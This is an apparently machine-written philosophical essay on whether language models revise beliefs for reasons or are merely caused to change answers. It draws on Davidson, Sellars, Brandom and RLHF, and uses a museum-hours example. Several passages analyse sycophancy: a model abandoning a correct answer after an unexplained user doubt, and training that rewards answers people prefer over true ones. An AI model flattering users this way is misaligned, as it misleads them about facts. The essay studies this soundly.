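# Whether language models revise commitments in the light of truth or are only caused to change their answers

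## How does revising a belief for a reason differ from being caused to change?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by calculating which words are likely to follow the text it has received so far. Chatbots often change an answer when the user objects or supplies a document, frequently with the words "You are right, I was mistaken". A person who says this usually means that they believed something, learned that it was false, and gave it up for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether anything similar happens in a language model, or whether its output simply changes because its input did. Their disagreement rests on an older question about what it takes for a person to believe something for a reason, rather than just being caused to believe it.

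Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the city museum, and the model answers that the museum is closed on Mondays, when it is actually open. In version A, the user replies, "I think it is open, are you sure?" In version B, the user pastes in the museum's official notice, which lists Monday opening hours. In both versions, the model then gives the same correct answer: "You are right, I was mistaken. The museum is open on Mondays."

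Most people would call the change in version B a correction but would hesitate to say the same of version A. The user's reply in version A carries some information, since someone who thinks the museum is open may have walked past it last Monday. But the user gives no reason for the opinion, and the model would probably have changed its answer just as readily if its first answer had been right.

### What happens inside the model

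Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates about these systems, describe the machinery. A language model is a neural network, that is, layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network predicts text well. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens before it:

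P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back into the network and repeats until the answer is complete. A component called attention lets the network's encoding of each token draw on the other tokens in proportion to their relevance. This is how the network can connect "it" in the user's reply with "museum" several lines earlier.

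The text that the network works on while it answers is its context. When the user replies, the program runs again over a longer context, which now holds the first question, the model's own first answer and the reply. Write *c* for the conversation up to and including that first answer, *a* for the user's doubt and *b* for the notice. The probability that matters is P("open" | *c*, *a*) in version A and P("open" | *c*, *b*) in version B. The weights are the same in both, and the same as when the model produced "closed". Only the context differs. At this level of description there is no distinction between a doubt and a notice: each is a string of tokens that shifts the probabilities of later tokens. (These are probabilities of words. Whether a model also has degrees of confidence about museums, of the kind that Bayesian calculation could govern, is a further question.)

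This is in-context updating, in which new material in the context changes the answer without changing the weights. Developers can also change a model's answers by training it further or by editing its weights directly. According to Millière and Buckner, a chatbot has already gone through two stages of training, a long one on an enormous body of text and a later one in which developers adjust its behaviour with sample conversations and human rankings of its responses. If the developer now added many texts in which the museum opens on Mondays, the training algorithm would shift the weights to make such texts more probable, and the model could then answer "open" in new conversations with no notice in the context. To edit the weights directly, an engineer works out which ones link the museum with "closed" and overwrites them, without running the ordinary training process.

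Researchers also intervene on a network's activations, the temporary internal values it computes while processing a text. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to "flip" one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even though no move in the transcript had changed that square. The intervention shows that an internal state can govern output in an orderly way even when outside interference produced that state.

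Direct editing looks like the clearest case of change without a reason, because the engineer could install "open" or "closed" just as easily whatever the museum's hours are. Further training is harder to classify, since the added texts may contain evidence. In-context updating, which occurs in both versions of the museum exchange, most resembles one person persuading another.

The formula above does not establish that reasons play no part. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that, because training rewarded a network for predicting tokens, the network does nothing else. Similarly, a physiologist could describe a person's change of mind entirely in terms of neurons firing, and the description might be correct and complete as physiology without settling whether the person had a good reason.

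### Causes and reasons

Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves from platform 4. In one case, she takes a drug that convinces her it leaves from platform 9. In another, she reads on the departures board that it leaves from platform 9. An event causes her new belief in both cases, and the belief may be true in both. But what the board shows bears on where the train leaves from, and the drug's chemistry does not. If a companion asks why she believes it is platform 9, she can cite the board as a reason for the companion to believe it too. Citing the drug would only explain how she became convinced. Learning that a drug caused her belief would also give her a reason to check it, whereas learning that the board caused it would, if anything, reassure her.

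Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, draws a distinction that explains what is odd about belief-inducing pills. A consideration can count in favour of a belief by bearing on whether the belief is true or on whether it would be good to have. The butler's desire for revenge, for example, bears on whether he committed the murder. Now suppose that a witness will die unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but finding that reason convincing only makes her believe that it would be useful to think so. To believe he is innocent, she would need a pill or some other indirect means. Evidence requires no such further step, because being convinced that the evidence shows the butler is guilty already is believing that he is guilty.

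The same fact can be evidence for a belief and also make the belief attractive to hold. In Hieronymi's example, it is Friday and a student has an exam on Wednesday. The delay gives her time to study, which makes it more likely that she will do well, and it also makes the belief that she will do well a pleasant one to have over the weekend. The user's "I think it is open" in version A can likewise affect the answer in two ways. It is weak evidence that the museum is open, since the user may know, and it also suggests which answer the user would like to read, which has no bearing on the museum's hours. The transcript alone does not show which of these affected the answer. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of models to endorse what the user appears to think, are designed to separate them.

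Hieronymi (2008) argues in *Responsibility for Believing* that to believe something is to have settled a question for oneself. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays has answered the question of whether it is. Hieronymi means that the belief itself is the answer, not that a separate mental event of settling takes place. So we can always rightly ask a believer "Why do you believe that?", meaning what considerations she takes to support her answer, rather than how the belief arose. If she sees that her support is inadequate, she will drop the belief, so far as she is rational.

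Hieronymi takes this use of "why" from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, along with a comparison. If a man is asked how much money is in his pocket and says "None", he has answered the question. If he says he has no pockets, he has rejected the question because it assumed something false. Similarly, "I have no particular reason" is an answer to "Why do you believe that?", though often a poor one. In the museum example, the disagreement over language models is about whether the question applies at all. Someone who thinks the model in version A caved in for no good reason is still treating it as a believer. A thoroughgoing sceptic thinks the model never settled anything about the museum, so asking for its reasons in either version assumes something false. The first criticism cannot support the sceptic's position, because it assumes that the model did have a belief.

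Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), made a related point about knowledge. He considered a speaker who reliably says "This is green" in front of green things. A thermometer is reliable in the same way, and Sellars thought such reliability was not enough for knowledge. The report must also have authority, in that others can infer from it that something green is there, and the speaker must recognise that authority by knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things. To call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where a speaker justifies claims and must be able to justify them, rather than to describe it empirically. This kind of description concerns which statements support, conflict with or undermine one another, and whether a speaker is right or wrong to make them. Sellars added that if regularity were enough for following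 a rule, thunder would be following a rule when it comes after lightning. Robert Brandom later built an account of language around norms of this kind.

Sellars sets a high standard, but for knowledge rather than belief as such. Young children and animals seem to believe a good deal without knowing anything about the reliability of their own reports. His distinction between two kinds of description still applies to the museum example, and both descriptions can be true of the same episode. "The notice raised the probability of 'open'" describes a cause and its effect, as we might for a thermometer, while "The notice shows that the museum is open" treats the notice as a reason and so belongs in what Sellars calls the space of reasons.

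An event can have both a cause and a reason, so finding the cause does not rule the reason out. When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, the prevailing view was that a person's reason for acting is not the kind of thing that can cause the action. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Davidson argued that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it because of that reason. For example, a woman may have a good reason to visit her aunt, who is ill, but visit her only to borrow money. Both considerations would make sense of the visit, but only the wish to borrow money explains it, and the natural way to mark the difference is to say that this wish caused her to go.

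Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, notes a presumption in favour of treating belief and action alike here, and the argument transfers easily. Our traveller may have seen the departures board but changed her mind only because a confident stranger told her to. She then has a good reason for her new belief but doesn't hold it for that reason. Philosophers call the missing connection the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most analyses explain it in terms of a reason causing a belief.

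If that is right, the fact that a language model was caused to change its answer cannot by itself count against the claim that it revised a belief for a reason. Light from the board strikes the traveller's eyes, neurons fire, and she turns towards platform 9. Even the best human examples of changing one's mind for a reason involve physical causes at every step, and on Davidson's view they must, since otherwise the reason would have no effect. Anyone who objects that the model did not revise a belief must therefore identify something present in the traveller's case and missing from the model's. But the fact that people are causal systems too does not show that every causal system that changes its output has revised a belief.

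### When a reason causes a belief in the wrong way

One belief can cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. Rattled by this belief, he spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helps cause his belief about his leg, but it is not evidence for it. Davidson had found the same problem in his own theory of action. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, yet he did not let go on purpose. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions.

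These are deviant causal chains, and version B of the museum exchange could contain one. Suppose the model had learned in training that users who paste in a long document straight after an answer usually disagree with that answer. The notice would then cause the change from "closed" to "open", and it is a good reason for that change, but the hours printed on it would have played no part. One could test this by replacing the notice with another of the same length and layout that lists Monday as closed. If the model still apologises and answers "open", the notice affected it the way Sylvia affects the man with the tea. This test is much easier to run on a model than on a person, because one can restore the earlier conversation exactly and change a single word.

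Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the causal account. Kevin McCain's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, treats one thing as a cause of another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. It then requires a reason to cause the belief directly, with no intermediate link. This handles Sylvia's case, because the pain in the leg directly causes the belief about the leg. But it also causes trouble for long chains of reasoning. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, her final belief depends on the original evidence but, in McCain's sense, is not based on it. A model that writes out several intermediate steps before answering would raise the same difficulty.

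Ru Ye adds a different condition. The reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person believes that the reason supports that belief. The man with the tea fails this condition because he does not think that seeing Sylvia is evidence about his leg. Ye's condition is close to Paul Boghossian's requirement, which Millière and Buckner discuss, that someone who draws an inference must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If that is the standard, a model can revise for a reason only if it has beliefs, including beliefs about what supports what. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists find the requirement too intellectual, because it would rule out reasoning in animals and much unconscious reasoning in people. Ye replies that the belief about support can be a direct awareness that one thing supports another, without being put into words.

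Turri's proposal requires less of the believer. On his account, a person believes something for a reason if the way the reason causes the belief displays the person's cognitive traits. These are settled dispositions to form or keep beliefs in certain circumstances, such as taking experience at face value. The route from Sylvia to the sore leg displays no such disposition. This condition suits language models better than Ye's, since we can ask whether a model brings its answers into line with relevant documents across museums, train times and drug doses, and whether the museum case fits that pattern. Millière and Buckner report a similar distinction by Nicholas Shea. Some transitions merely map a particular input to a particular output through learned correlation, while others apply a procedure that works the same whatever the subject matter. A model that could work out the answer for any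 day from any timetable would be doing more than reacting to the words "official notice".

A habit of deferring to whoever spoke last is also a settled disposition, and people who have it form beliefs for a reason, though a bad one. If models can believe things at all, version A might then be a revision for a poor reason and not a mere causal change. The two versions would differ in how good the reason was. Theories of the basing relation were never meant to rule out bad reasons, so anyone who uses them to show that a pliable model does not revise at all needs a further argument.

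Others have tried to explain the basing relation without appealing to what caused the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists three alternatives: that the reason seems to the person to be a good one, that the person would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason, and that the person would cite the reason if asked. The second gives another usable test, because the user in version B could add that the notice dates from last summer and see whether the model still answers "open". The third seems much too easy for a language model to meet. Such a system is good at producing plausible justifications on request, and a fluent justification may have had nothing to do with the answer it accompanies.

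Philosophers disagree, even about people, over whether a belief can rest on a reason that played no part in causing it. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence, but the case is so gruesome that the argument alone could never have persuaded him. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give him knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing and held that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if the cards alone determine his belief. Goldman seems right, at least when the aim is to explain why someone changed an answer, because a good argument that made no difference to the change cannot be the reason it happened.

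### What has to be added

Most of the terms needed to state the question precisely come from the study of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. An actor who says "The museum is closed on Mondays" on stage asserts nothing about any museum, and neither does someone who reads the line aloud from a leaflet to mock its spelling. Guessing is not asserting either, because a guesser does not vouch for the guess the way someone asserting it would.

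A museum attendant who tells a visitor that the museum is closed on Mondays takes on a commitment, which is an obligation to stand by the claim, defend it against fair challenges and give it up if it is defeated. Some philosophers stress the blame that speakers risk if the claim is false. Others, including Brandom, stress the duty to answer challenges and the permission hearers gain to repeat the claim and draw conclusions from it. Entitlement is the justification that gives a speaker the right to a commitment. The attendant is entitled to her claim if she has read this year's schedule. If she is going on a hunch, she has the commitment without the entitlement, even if her claim is true.

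Retracting an assertion cancels the commitment it created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "How do you know that?" and "That's not true!" as the usual challenges to an assertion, and on one account a speaker who faces a fair challenge must either defend the claim or retract it. In version A, "Are you sure?" is a mild challenge, and if the model had no grounds for "closed", it was right to withdraw that claim. But a speaker who merely discovers that she has no grounds should end up saying that she does not know. The model instead went straight on to assert "open", with only the user's unexplained opinion as new support.

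A belief or statement is answerable to truth if it counts as mistaken, and ought to be given up, when it is false. Being caused by something is not enough to make it answerable in this way. Millière and Buckner illustrate the point with a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state of these cells means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. The response to a bee is an error only if the state has the function of indicating flies. In their view, this capacity to be incorrect distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect. Most theories derive the capacity from the function that a state acquired through evolution or learning.

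Causal updating is any change in a system's state or output that an input produces, whether or not the change is warranted. It occurs in both versions of the museum exchange, and in a thermostat. Revision for a reason is a change of belief that someone makes because a consideration bears on whether the belief is true. It requires three things beyond causal updating. First, the new input must bear on the question, as the notice clearly does and the user's opinion does a little. Second, the input must produce the change because of that bearing and not because of incidental features such as length or tone, which experimenters can check by altering the input. Third, the model must already have had its own answer to the question about Mondays, one that was mistaken if the museum was open and for which one could rightly ask its reasons. A model could pass every test of the second condition and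 still fail the third, because its answers could follow the evidence about the museum closely even if it had never held a belief about the museum to revise.

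## What does it take to follow a norm rather than merely behave in line with it?

Suppose the model does well on tests like these. It answers "open" when the museum's notice lists Monday hours and "closed" when it does not, regardless of how long the notice is or how the user presents it. Its behaviour then fits a norm, a standard by which some performances count as correct and others as mistakes. The norm might be "Give up a claim when good evidence shows that it is false." But following a norm takes more than behaving in line with it. Planets move in line with Kepler's laws without following them the way a driver follows a speed limit. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, we would fault the astronomers' prediction rather than the planet.

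### Why behaviour alone does not fix a rule

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher asks a pupil to write a series of numbers, adding two each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he was going on in the same way. His earlier answers don't disprove this, because they fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that" as well as they fit "add two".

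The point holds for any series. The formula 2*n* gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four terms, and so does

f(*n*) = 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

because the added product is zero whenever *n* is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The fifth term is 10 on the simple formula and 34 on the longer one. Multiplying the product by any other number gives yet another rule, and a longer list of terms only needs a longer product. So any finite run of behaviour fits infinitely many rules that disagree about what comes next. A thousand correct answers about museums might fit both "Believe the current official notice" and "Believe whatever document the user pasted last", if the testers never pasted an outdated notice. They can add that case, but other pairs of rules will still agree on everything they have tested.

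Even if the pupil has a rule in mind, he still has to apply it. "Add two" settles what he should write after 1000 only if he understands it as the teacher does. If a second rule fixes how to understand the first, he has to understand the second rule too, and so on without end. A developer who writes "Correct any statement that turns out to be false" into a model's instructions runs into the same difficulty. The instruction adds tokens to the context, and the model's response to them depends on its earlier training.

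In 1982, Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument that no fact about a person's past behaviour or state of mind settles which rule the person is following. The argument is primarily about people, so anyone who uses it against machines has to explain how people escape it. Many readers conclude that shared public practice settles which rule a person is following. Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, starts from that conclusion and notes that some philosophers use it in favour of language models, arguing that if nothing inner is needed, a sufficiently good performance might be enough. Tinto replies that performing well is not the same as taking part in the practice.

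### Two answers that Brandom rejects

Robert Brandom begins by rejecting two simple views of rule-following, both of which Sambrotta (2026) sets out in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*.

Regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, implies that the pupil who writes 1004 could never make a mistake, because some regularity covers whatever he writes. If we say that he has departed from the *right* regularity, we have brought in a standard that his behaviour did not supply.

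Regulism is the view that following a rule always means consulting an explicit statement of it. This leads to a regress, because one can consult a rule well or badly, and telling the difference would require a further rule, which one could also consult well or badly.

Both views have counterparts in artificial intelligence. Sambrotta's earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (2023), connects the idea that every skill rests on explicit rules with symbolic AI, the older research programme whose engineers tried to write such rules into code. A language model picks up regularities from text, and nobody writes the rules of evidence into its weights, so it is natural to suspect that it has only regularities. But people rarely consult explicit rules either when they weigh evidence, so something else must distinguish them from the planets. Philosophers have looked for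 this difference in a person's dispositions, in how she regards her own reasons, and in her dealings with other speakers.

### A stable response to good reasons

On a dispositional account, someone follows the norms of evidence if she has a stable tendency to change her mind in response to good reasons and not bad ones. Turri's view of believing for a reason, which involves settled habits of forming beliefs, is dispositional. Unlike a record of past behaviour, a disposition covers cases that never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

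For a model, the test follows directly. Let *c* again be the conversation up to the answer "closed". Let *g* be a good reason to think the museum is open, and let *h* be something with no bearing on the matter, such as an irritable tone or a page of extra text. The model has the disposition to the extent that

P("open" | *c*, *g*) is much higher than P("open" | *c*), while P("open" | *c*, *h*) is about the same as P("open" | *c*)

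for many choices of *g* and *h* and across many subjects. A careful tester would include awkward cases: last year's notice, a notice from a museum of the same name in another city, a notice whose Monday hours are for school groups only. The test makes no assumptions about consciousness, and its results come in degrees.

Kripke's main objection is that people also have stable dispositions to make mistakes. A woman who regularly forgets to carry when she adds long numbers is following the rule for addition badly, even though her dispositions perfectly fit a different rule. If a model regularly overlooks the words "except on public holidays", we cannot determine whether it is following the full rule badly or following a different rule well by listing more of its dispositions. Sambrotta similarly objects to treating machine inference as understanding, arguing that what a claim implies depends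 on the norms speakers bind themselves by, not on the inferences they are disposed to make.

In the test above, the tester decided what counted as a good reason, so a dispositional account needs a standard from somewhere else. One candidate is the function that a disposition acquired through learning, which for a model means training. The test is still worth running, because a model that failed it badly could hardly be following the norm on any of these accounts.

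### Taking the notice to show something

Paul Boghossian's condition is that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason, so a reliable response is not enough. This rules out mere association, as when the word "salt" makes someone think of pepper. By this condition, a model in the museum example revises for a reason only if it drops "closed" because it takes the notice to count against "closed".

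It is hard to say what this taking consists in. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 what happens if we treat it as one more premise. Suppose someone accepts these two claims:

1. The official notice lists Monday hours.
2. If the official notice lists Monday hours, the museum is open on Mondays.

She should conclude that the museum is open on Mondays. But if she must first accept a third premise, that the conclusion is true if claims 1 and 2 are true, then she will need a fourth to connect all three with the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on, and she will never reach the conclusion. This is Wittgenstein's regress again. Anyone who accepts Boghossian's condition must therefore understand taking as something other than accepting a further premise, as Ye tries to do with the idea of a direct awareness of support.

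A test of this condition has to separate what the model treats as support from what it concludes. An experimenter could ask it, in fresh conversations, which documents would establish a museum's current hours, and then check whether those judgements predict when it abandons the answer "closed". After the model switches to "open", she could also tell it that the staff never update the notice, and see whether it becomes unsure again. A model does not meet the condition if it calls last year's notice worthless when asked but changes its answer in response to one in conversation. A model whose judgements and revisions agree might meet it, but training could also have produced that agreement by shaping the two separately. To rule that out, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents one thing as supporting another, and show that blocking this state also blocks the revision.

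### Keeping score

Brandom locates the standard in how speakers treat one another. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018) summarises his view that to understand a claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. On this view, participants in a conversation track all this for one another, as if keeping score in a game, and each new claim changes the score.

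Speakers are often committed to more than they realise. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, explains Brandom's distinction between the commitments a speaker acknowledges and those that follow from what she has said, given the other commitments in play. Brandom's example is a berry that someone calls red. A red raspberry is probably ripe, but a red blackberry is not, because ripe blackberries are black. The speaker may not have thought about ripeness, but a listener who knows which berry it is can hold her to the consequence.

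Suppose the model's first answer in the museum conversation was "The museum is closed on Mondays, so go on Tuesday." The user, keeping score, records that the model is committed to the claim that the museum is closed on Mondays. She also records its consequences, for instance that anyone who turns up next Monday will find the doors locked, although the model did not mention next Monday. Because nobody has challenged the claim, she treats the model as entitled to it. That allows her to repeat it to a friend and, if the friend objects, to refer the friend back to the model.

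Now she pastes in the official notice and says that the museum is open on Mondays. Her claim is incompatible with the model's in Brandom's sense, meaning that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. On her score, the model is still committed to the claim that the museum is closed on Mondays but no longer entitled to it. The model can defend the claim, perhaps by pointing out that the notice is old, or withdraw it.

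The model answers, "You are right, I was mistaken. The museum is open on Mondays." If the user accepts this as a genuine withdrawal, she strikes out "closed" and whatever depended on it, enters "open", and treats the model as entitled to that claim because of the notice. The advice to go on Tuesday has lost its support, even though the model has not mentioned it again. If the model writes ten lines later that Tuesday is the earliest day she can visit, she can object that this conflicts with its correction.

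The score is different in version A, where the user says only that she thinks the museum is open and asks whether the model is sure. Speakers can get an entitlement from someone else's testimony, so the model might appeal to hers. But she asked because she was not certain, and she cannot rely on the model's new answer because its only basis is what she said. Neither is more entitled to say "open" than before, although both now say it.

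This account avoids the regress because people correct one another in practice, without looking up a rule each time. It also allows for error, since what the pupil writes can differ from what others accept as correct. A critic will point out that the community's corrections are also a finite run of behaviour, and that a whole community can be wrong about a museum's hours. Brandom answers that corrections can themselves be corrected, and that every scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker is committed to from what the scorekeeper takes to be true. One of the most disputed points in his philosophy is whether that is enough to make claims answerable to a truth independent of everyone's opinion.

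### A small test with a Claude model

Brandom's account suggests testing a model by challenging it over several turns to see whether it withdraws commitments it is no longer entitled to, along with whatever follows from them. In November 2025, Muhammad tried a small version of this test with one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. He asked it to answer in 150 to 200 words whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and it recommended regulation instead. Muhammad read the answer as committing the model to four claims, namely that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies, that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort", that they carry real risks such as dependency, and that a ban would be disproportionate.

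Muhammad's second prompt asked the model to reconsider its answer in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted that these were serious concerns and called for stricter regulation, but it still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. It never revisited its first answer's assumption about how freely users choose. Muhammad objects that if companies exploit loneliness for profit, users are choosing less freely than that answer assumed.

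The third prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model acknowledged "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. It never said that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would look like but did not make one.

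This is a single exchange with one model on one topic, and Muhammad himself calls the test narrow. He published it in *The Oracle*, which is, by its own description, York University's undergraduate philosophy review. The model's answer can also be read more charitably. Muhammad stipulated the studies and did not produce them, and it is reasonable to answer with an "if" when the evidence is only stipulated. If the model had immediately declared its earlier claim false, it would have been open to the complaint we made about version A. The conflict is also not very sharp, since something can comfort a lonely person tonight and leave him worse off after a year, as alcohol can. A museum's opening hours would make a better test, because a museum cannot be both open and closed at the same time.

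Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have answered the same way. He replies that a person belongs to a practice in which others can later hold her to what she said, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers except the reader's habit of connecting them. This reply changes the argument, because if the model has no standing in the practice, even the words "My claim about comfort was false" would not have been a withdrawal, and no answer to the third prompt could have made a difference.

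### Do models only conform to patterns?

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" defends that more sweeping position. Sambrotta, who accepts and extends its argument, summarizes it as follows. Understanding a claim means mastering its place in a network of reasons. That network consists of norms, which exist only because speakers treat one another as committed, entitled, right or wrong. A language model learns statistical regularities in how words occur together, and no regularity, however intricate, amounts to a norm. So the model's answers conform to the rules of reasoning, but the model does not follow those rules. When it offers reasons or takes a claim back, it is simulating doing so.

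The claim that regularities are not norms is well supported by Wittgenstein's example of the pupil who, told to keep adding 2, writes 1004 after 1000. But a system that works by regularities could still follow norms, as people do even though their neurons work by regularities. The argument that models don't follow norms therefore depends mainly on the claim that they lack standing, because they are outside the arrangement in which people hold one another to account.

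Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that people assess a model's outputs and take responsibility for using them, while the model keeps no score of its own. He calls the criterion for undertaking a commitment "positional" and accepts that no behavioural evidence could satisfy it. The criterion for being a judge is similar, which gives his view some support. However well a retired lawyer decides practice cases, she is not a judge unless someone appoints her. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. Yet if standing depends on how people treat a speaker, as Brandom thinks, it matters that users already say things like "But you told me it was closed". Fenoglio has to say that these users are assessing the output, not holding the model to it, and in an ordinary conversation it may be hard to tell which a user is doing.

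Marchettoni (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same philosophy. The paper draws on Brandom to argue that an AI system can occupy the space of reasons if it can play the game of giving and asking for them, and that the complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent this.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, go further and propose inferentialism, Brandom's theory that the meaning of an expression is its role in reasoning, as the right theory of meaning for language models. Their best evidence concerns what Sellars called material inference, such as moving directly from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit". Sellars and Brandom think this inference is good as it stands, though a traditional logician would say it needs the premise that all apples are fruit. In their view, formal logic came later as a way of spelling out such inferences.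 Arai and Tsugawa argue that models fit this picture well because they learn from examples of use which statements people infer from which, without anyone programming in the laws of logic, and whatever formal logic they manage grows out of that. The theory also suits models because it explains meaning without first assuming intentions or an inner life.

This is a good reason to think that a model's sentences can stand in the right relations to one another, but a weaker reason to think that the model is bound by those relations. Arai and Tsugawa themselves observe that a model learns the link between "bachelor" and "unmarried" by the same process it would use to learn a link between "brown cow" and "dangerous" if its training texts contained one. On Brandom's view, a material inference is good when participants in the practice would endorse it, and an inference can be common in a body of text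 without meeting that standard. Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing norms in a later stage of training, where people judge the model's answers.

### Children are corrected too

The main objection to the sceptics compares models with children. Children are not born following norms. They learn to follow them from adults who approve of some of what they say and correct the rest. Developers train models in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the objection, if correction turns a child into a follower of norms, the sceptics must explain why it would not do the same for a model.

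Arai and Tsugawa describe the procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt *x* and mark one as better. Call the preferred answer *y*₁ and the other *y*₂. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, by making this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E[ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and E stands for the average over all the comparisons. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, that comparison contributes about 0.69 to L. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, the contribution is about 0.13. So the reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before. If people prefer "I was mistaken, the notice lists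 Monday hours" to a repeated "closed", the language model becomes more likely to give answers like that.

Sambrotta replies that correcting a child involves more than adjusting her behaviour. An adult who tells a child she is wrong treats her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. Human feedback, he says, only tunes a model's statistics, and the norms the model masters are still about which words usually follow which.

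That last description fits the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, better than it fits this one. The formula above contains people's verdicts that one answer is better than another, not counts of which words occur together, and those verdicts are at least the raw material of a norm. The appeal to answerability also makes it hard to explain how children start following norms. A toddler who calls a cat a dog is not yet answerable for the claim, but her parents correct her as though she were. If correction counted only once she was answerable, no child could begin. If it is enough that adults treat her as answerable, the sceptic must explain why treating a model the same way would achieve nothing.

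In his earlier paper, Sambrotta offered a different explanation. To hold a speaker responsible, he argued, we must be able to teach it by sanctioning its mistakes, and today's machines cannot experience anything as punishment or reward. This runs together two requirements. Training does change a model in response to its mistakes, whether or not the model can suffer. And Brandom does not think that every sanction has to hurt: a speaker can also lose a standing she had, such as the right to be taken at her word. Users can withdraw that from a chatbot. (Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI Assertion*, make openness to sanction a condition of asserting anything at all.)

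The sceptic's case is stronger if it rests on what the child goes on to do. By four she disputes corrections and corrects her parents, so she has begun to keep score herself. Someone who ranks two answers for a developer is not addressing anybody, and the model cannot contest the ranking. Most of the later ratings come from the reward model, without a person involved. This difference is real, but it comes from how developers have arranged the training, and they could arrange it differently. Chatbots in use also sometimes challenge what users say, and experiments can measure how consistently they do so.

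The two kinds of correction also differ in what they reward. The formula depends only on which answer people preferred, and someone in a hurry may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Parents make the same mistake with children. But a child whose parents taught her that the museum is closed on Mondays may walk past it one Monday, see people going in, and find out that they were wrong.

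## Does anything in a model's training direct its answers at truth?

A model that answers "closed" may have pleased whoever trained it, just as the same answer would have pleased the child's parents. But its answer can be mistaken, and not just unwelcome to the user, only if something makes truth the standard for it. According to one theory, that standard comes from the model's history, which for a language model is mostly training.

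### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts helped earlier animals survive by pumping. A heart that stops pumping is still supposed to pump. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses the heart to introduce teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what mental states represent by what those states are for. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains how the philosopher Ruth Millikan extends this idea to language. A sentence can have a function that it fails to perform on some occasion, because the history of that kind of sentence determines its function.

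On the function account, a model's training history sets the standard for success and failure that the dispositional account lacked. If training strengthened the model's habits of answering because they produced true answers, then a false answer is a failure, even if the model gives it every time. But if training strengthened those habits because readers liked the results, a false answer counts as a success when readers like it.

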